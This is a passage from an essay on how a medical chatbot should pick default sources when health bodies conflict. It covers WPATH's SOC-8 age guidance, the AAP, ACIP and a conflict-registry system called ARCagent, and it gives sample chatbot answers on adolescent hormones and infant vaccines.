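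A wider lapse makes sense when the fault lies with the people or rules behind many claims.

| Fault | What the AI should stop relying on | What would restore the default |
|---|---|---|
| WPATH deleted the minimum ages without another vote | SOC-8's silence on age as a considered judgment | A new vote with published reasons, after a systematic review |
| SOC-8's wording overstates the evidence on adolescents | SOC-8's account of how certain that evidence is | Better studies, or wording that matches the existing ones |
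| WPATH claimed a veto over its reviewers' articles | WPATH's summaries of research, unless outsiders have checked them | A new edition whose reviewers are free to publish |
| The AAP issued its transition statement without a systematic review | The statement as a default on hormones | A published review, and advice that follows from it |
| Kennedy replaced ACIP's members and bypassed its usual selection process | The new panel's votes | A qualified panel that explains how it used the evidence |

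An apology or a victory in court wouldn't restore any of these defaults, because neither would correct the work. Once a body fixes the particular fault, the AI should treat its guidance as the default again, even if the guidance is still imperfect and critics still dislike it.

### Who should decide?

The developer should write the general rules and publish them before a dispute starts. It can test the same rule on both vaccines and hormones, which a parent can't do. But developers have interests of their own, such as federal contracts, so outsiders need to be able to see the rules and check how the AI applies them.

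The model has to apply those rules because nobody can foresee every new document, but it shouldn't be the only judge. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that when a retrieved text conflicts with a model's training, the model may keep relying on outdated knowledge or defer too much to a flawed document.

A clinic that deploys a chatbot can reasonably choose a local default. An English clinic has to follow NHS rules, and an American one might prefer the Endocrine Society's guideline to WPATH's. The clinic should tell patients which default it chose, and it shouldn't be able to change how the chatbot describes the evidence. Users should be able to ask for any body's position and to apply their own values. The chatbot shouldn't change its rating of the evidence just because a user insists that the evidence is strong or worthless.

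Developers could make these decisions auditable by borrowing from a system Chen built for chronic fatigue syndrome (*ARCagent*, 2026). Guidelines on that illness conflict. Britain's guideline body rejects cognitive behavioral therapy as a primary treatment, while a German institute, drawing on the same trial, found a short-term benefit. Chen wrote a registry that lists such conflicts and each source's position. When a question matches a listed topic and the retrieved sources disagree, the software prompts the model to present both positions and name who holds each. The registry is a plain-text file, so an expert can update it without retraining the model.

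The system scored 95.3% on Chen's 1,200 test questions, and the model it runs on, Grok-4.20, scored 91.1%. On questions about conflicting guidelines, the system scored 92.5% and Grok-4.20 scored 87.6%. A version that retrieved documents without the full conflict-handling method scored 86.2% on those questions, so retrieval alone doesn't make a model better at handling disagreement. Since Chen designed both the system and the test, the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

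Chen's system ranks passages about conflicts lower in ordinary searches and higher when users ask about a conflict. This would be a mistake for medical transition, because the parent of the 14-year-old may not know there is a conflict to ask about.

A developer could keep a similar public register of suspended defaults. Each entry would list the claim, the body, the documents, the body's reply, the date and what would end the suspension. The entry on WPATH's age guidance would include the emails in Alabama's exhibits and WPATH's public explanation about individualized care. Auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions before and after the entry took effect to check that its answers about age changed but its answers about voice therapy didn't.

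### Three sample answers

An AI should choose its default separately for each part of an answer. The default source for what a body recommends is its current document, and the default source for how certain the evidence is is the best independent review. The AI shouldn't have a default for values.

If someone asks what SOC-8 says about age, a chatbot could reply:

WPATH's current standards, SOC-8, set no minimum age for hormones or surgery, though they advise against phalloplasty before 18. Patients must have begun puberty before taking blockers, and must meet other criteria, such as lasting dysphoria and the maturity to consent. A 2022 draft suggested a minimum of 14 for hormones. WPATH cited no new evidence when it removed the suggested ages after the American Academy of Pediatrics objected. No good study compares starting hormones at 14 with starting at 16, so the lack of a minimum doesn't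 mean that age makes no difference. Whether standards should set a fixed age depends partly on whether you think it is worse to treat someone too early or to turn away someone who is ready.

SOC-8 is the right source here despite its faults, because the question is about its contents. The second paragraph stops the reader from mistaking those contents for a finding.

If the parent asks whether hormones would help their 14-year-old, the chatbot has to say much more about uncertainty:

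> They might, but nobody can predict that reliably for a particular child, and I can't examine yours. The Endocrine Society says that most adolescents can consent to hormones by 16, and allows an earlier start for compelling reasons under an expert team. WPATH sets no minimum age. Sweden limits hormones for minors to exceptional cases, and the US health department opposes them. Many states ban them for minors, so you may want to check the law where you live. In studies, depression and anxiety generally fell over about the first year, but the evidence is weak and most of those patients were older than 14. Hormones can impair fertility, and some of the changes they cause are permanent. Waiting can also have permanent effects if puberty continues. Weighing those effects against fertility and the chance that your child's feelings change is a question of values for you and your child to discuss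 with doctors. You could ask the clinic how it would assess your child and what support it would offer if you waited.

This answer uses the Endocrine Society's guideline for when specialists start treatment and the York and McMaster reviews for evidence on whether it works. It leaves out the recent US clinic survey, in which nearly all participants were satisfied with hormones. Drudge Retort reports that nearly 92% of them began hormones at 17 or younger, but not how many began at 14. If the parent asked about regret, the chatbot should cite the survey and mention that many people never replied. If the parent mentioned suicidal thoughts, urgent mental health care would come first, and the chatbot shouldn't promise that hormones prevent suicide.

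A parent who asks which vaccines are due at two months should get a much firmer answer:

> Your baby is due for vaccines against rotavirus, polio, pneumococcal disease and Hib, plus a combined one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The second hepatitis B dose is also due if your baby hasn't had it. As of December 2026, the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics both recommend all of these. It's RSV season, so your baby may also need the RSV antibody if they haven't had it and the mother wasn't vaccinated during pregnancy. There is strong evidence that these vaccines prevent serious illness. The rotavirus vaccine carries a small risk of bowel blockage, but the benefits far outweigh it, and babies need the first dose before 15 weeks. Parents can weigh small risks differently, but waiting would leave your baby unprotected for longer. If something worries you, your pediatrician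 can go through it with you.

Values take up less of this answer because few ways of weighing the benefits and risks would favor skipping the vaccines. The chatbot has no reason to begin with the dispute between the AAP and the CDC, because even the January schedule, which the court suspended, kept the polio, pneumococcal, Hib and combined vaccines routine for every baby. If the appeals court restores the votes of Kennedy's ACIP, the CDC's advice on hepatitis B could change. The chatbot would then have to update the first paragraph, but it would have no reason to change the second without new evidence.
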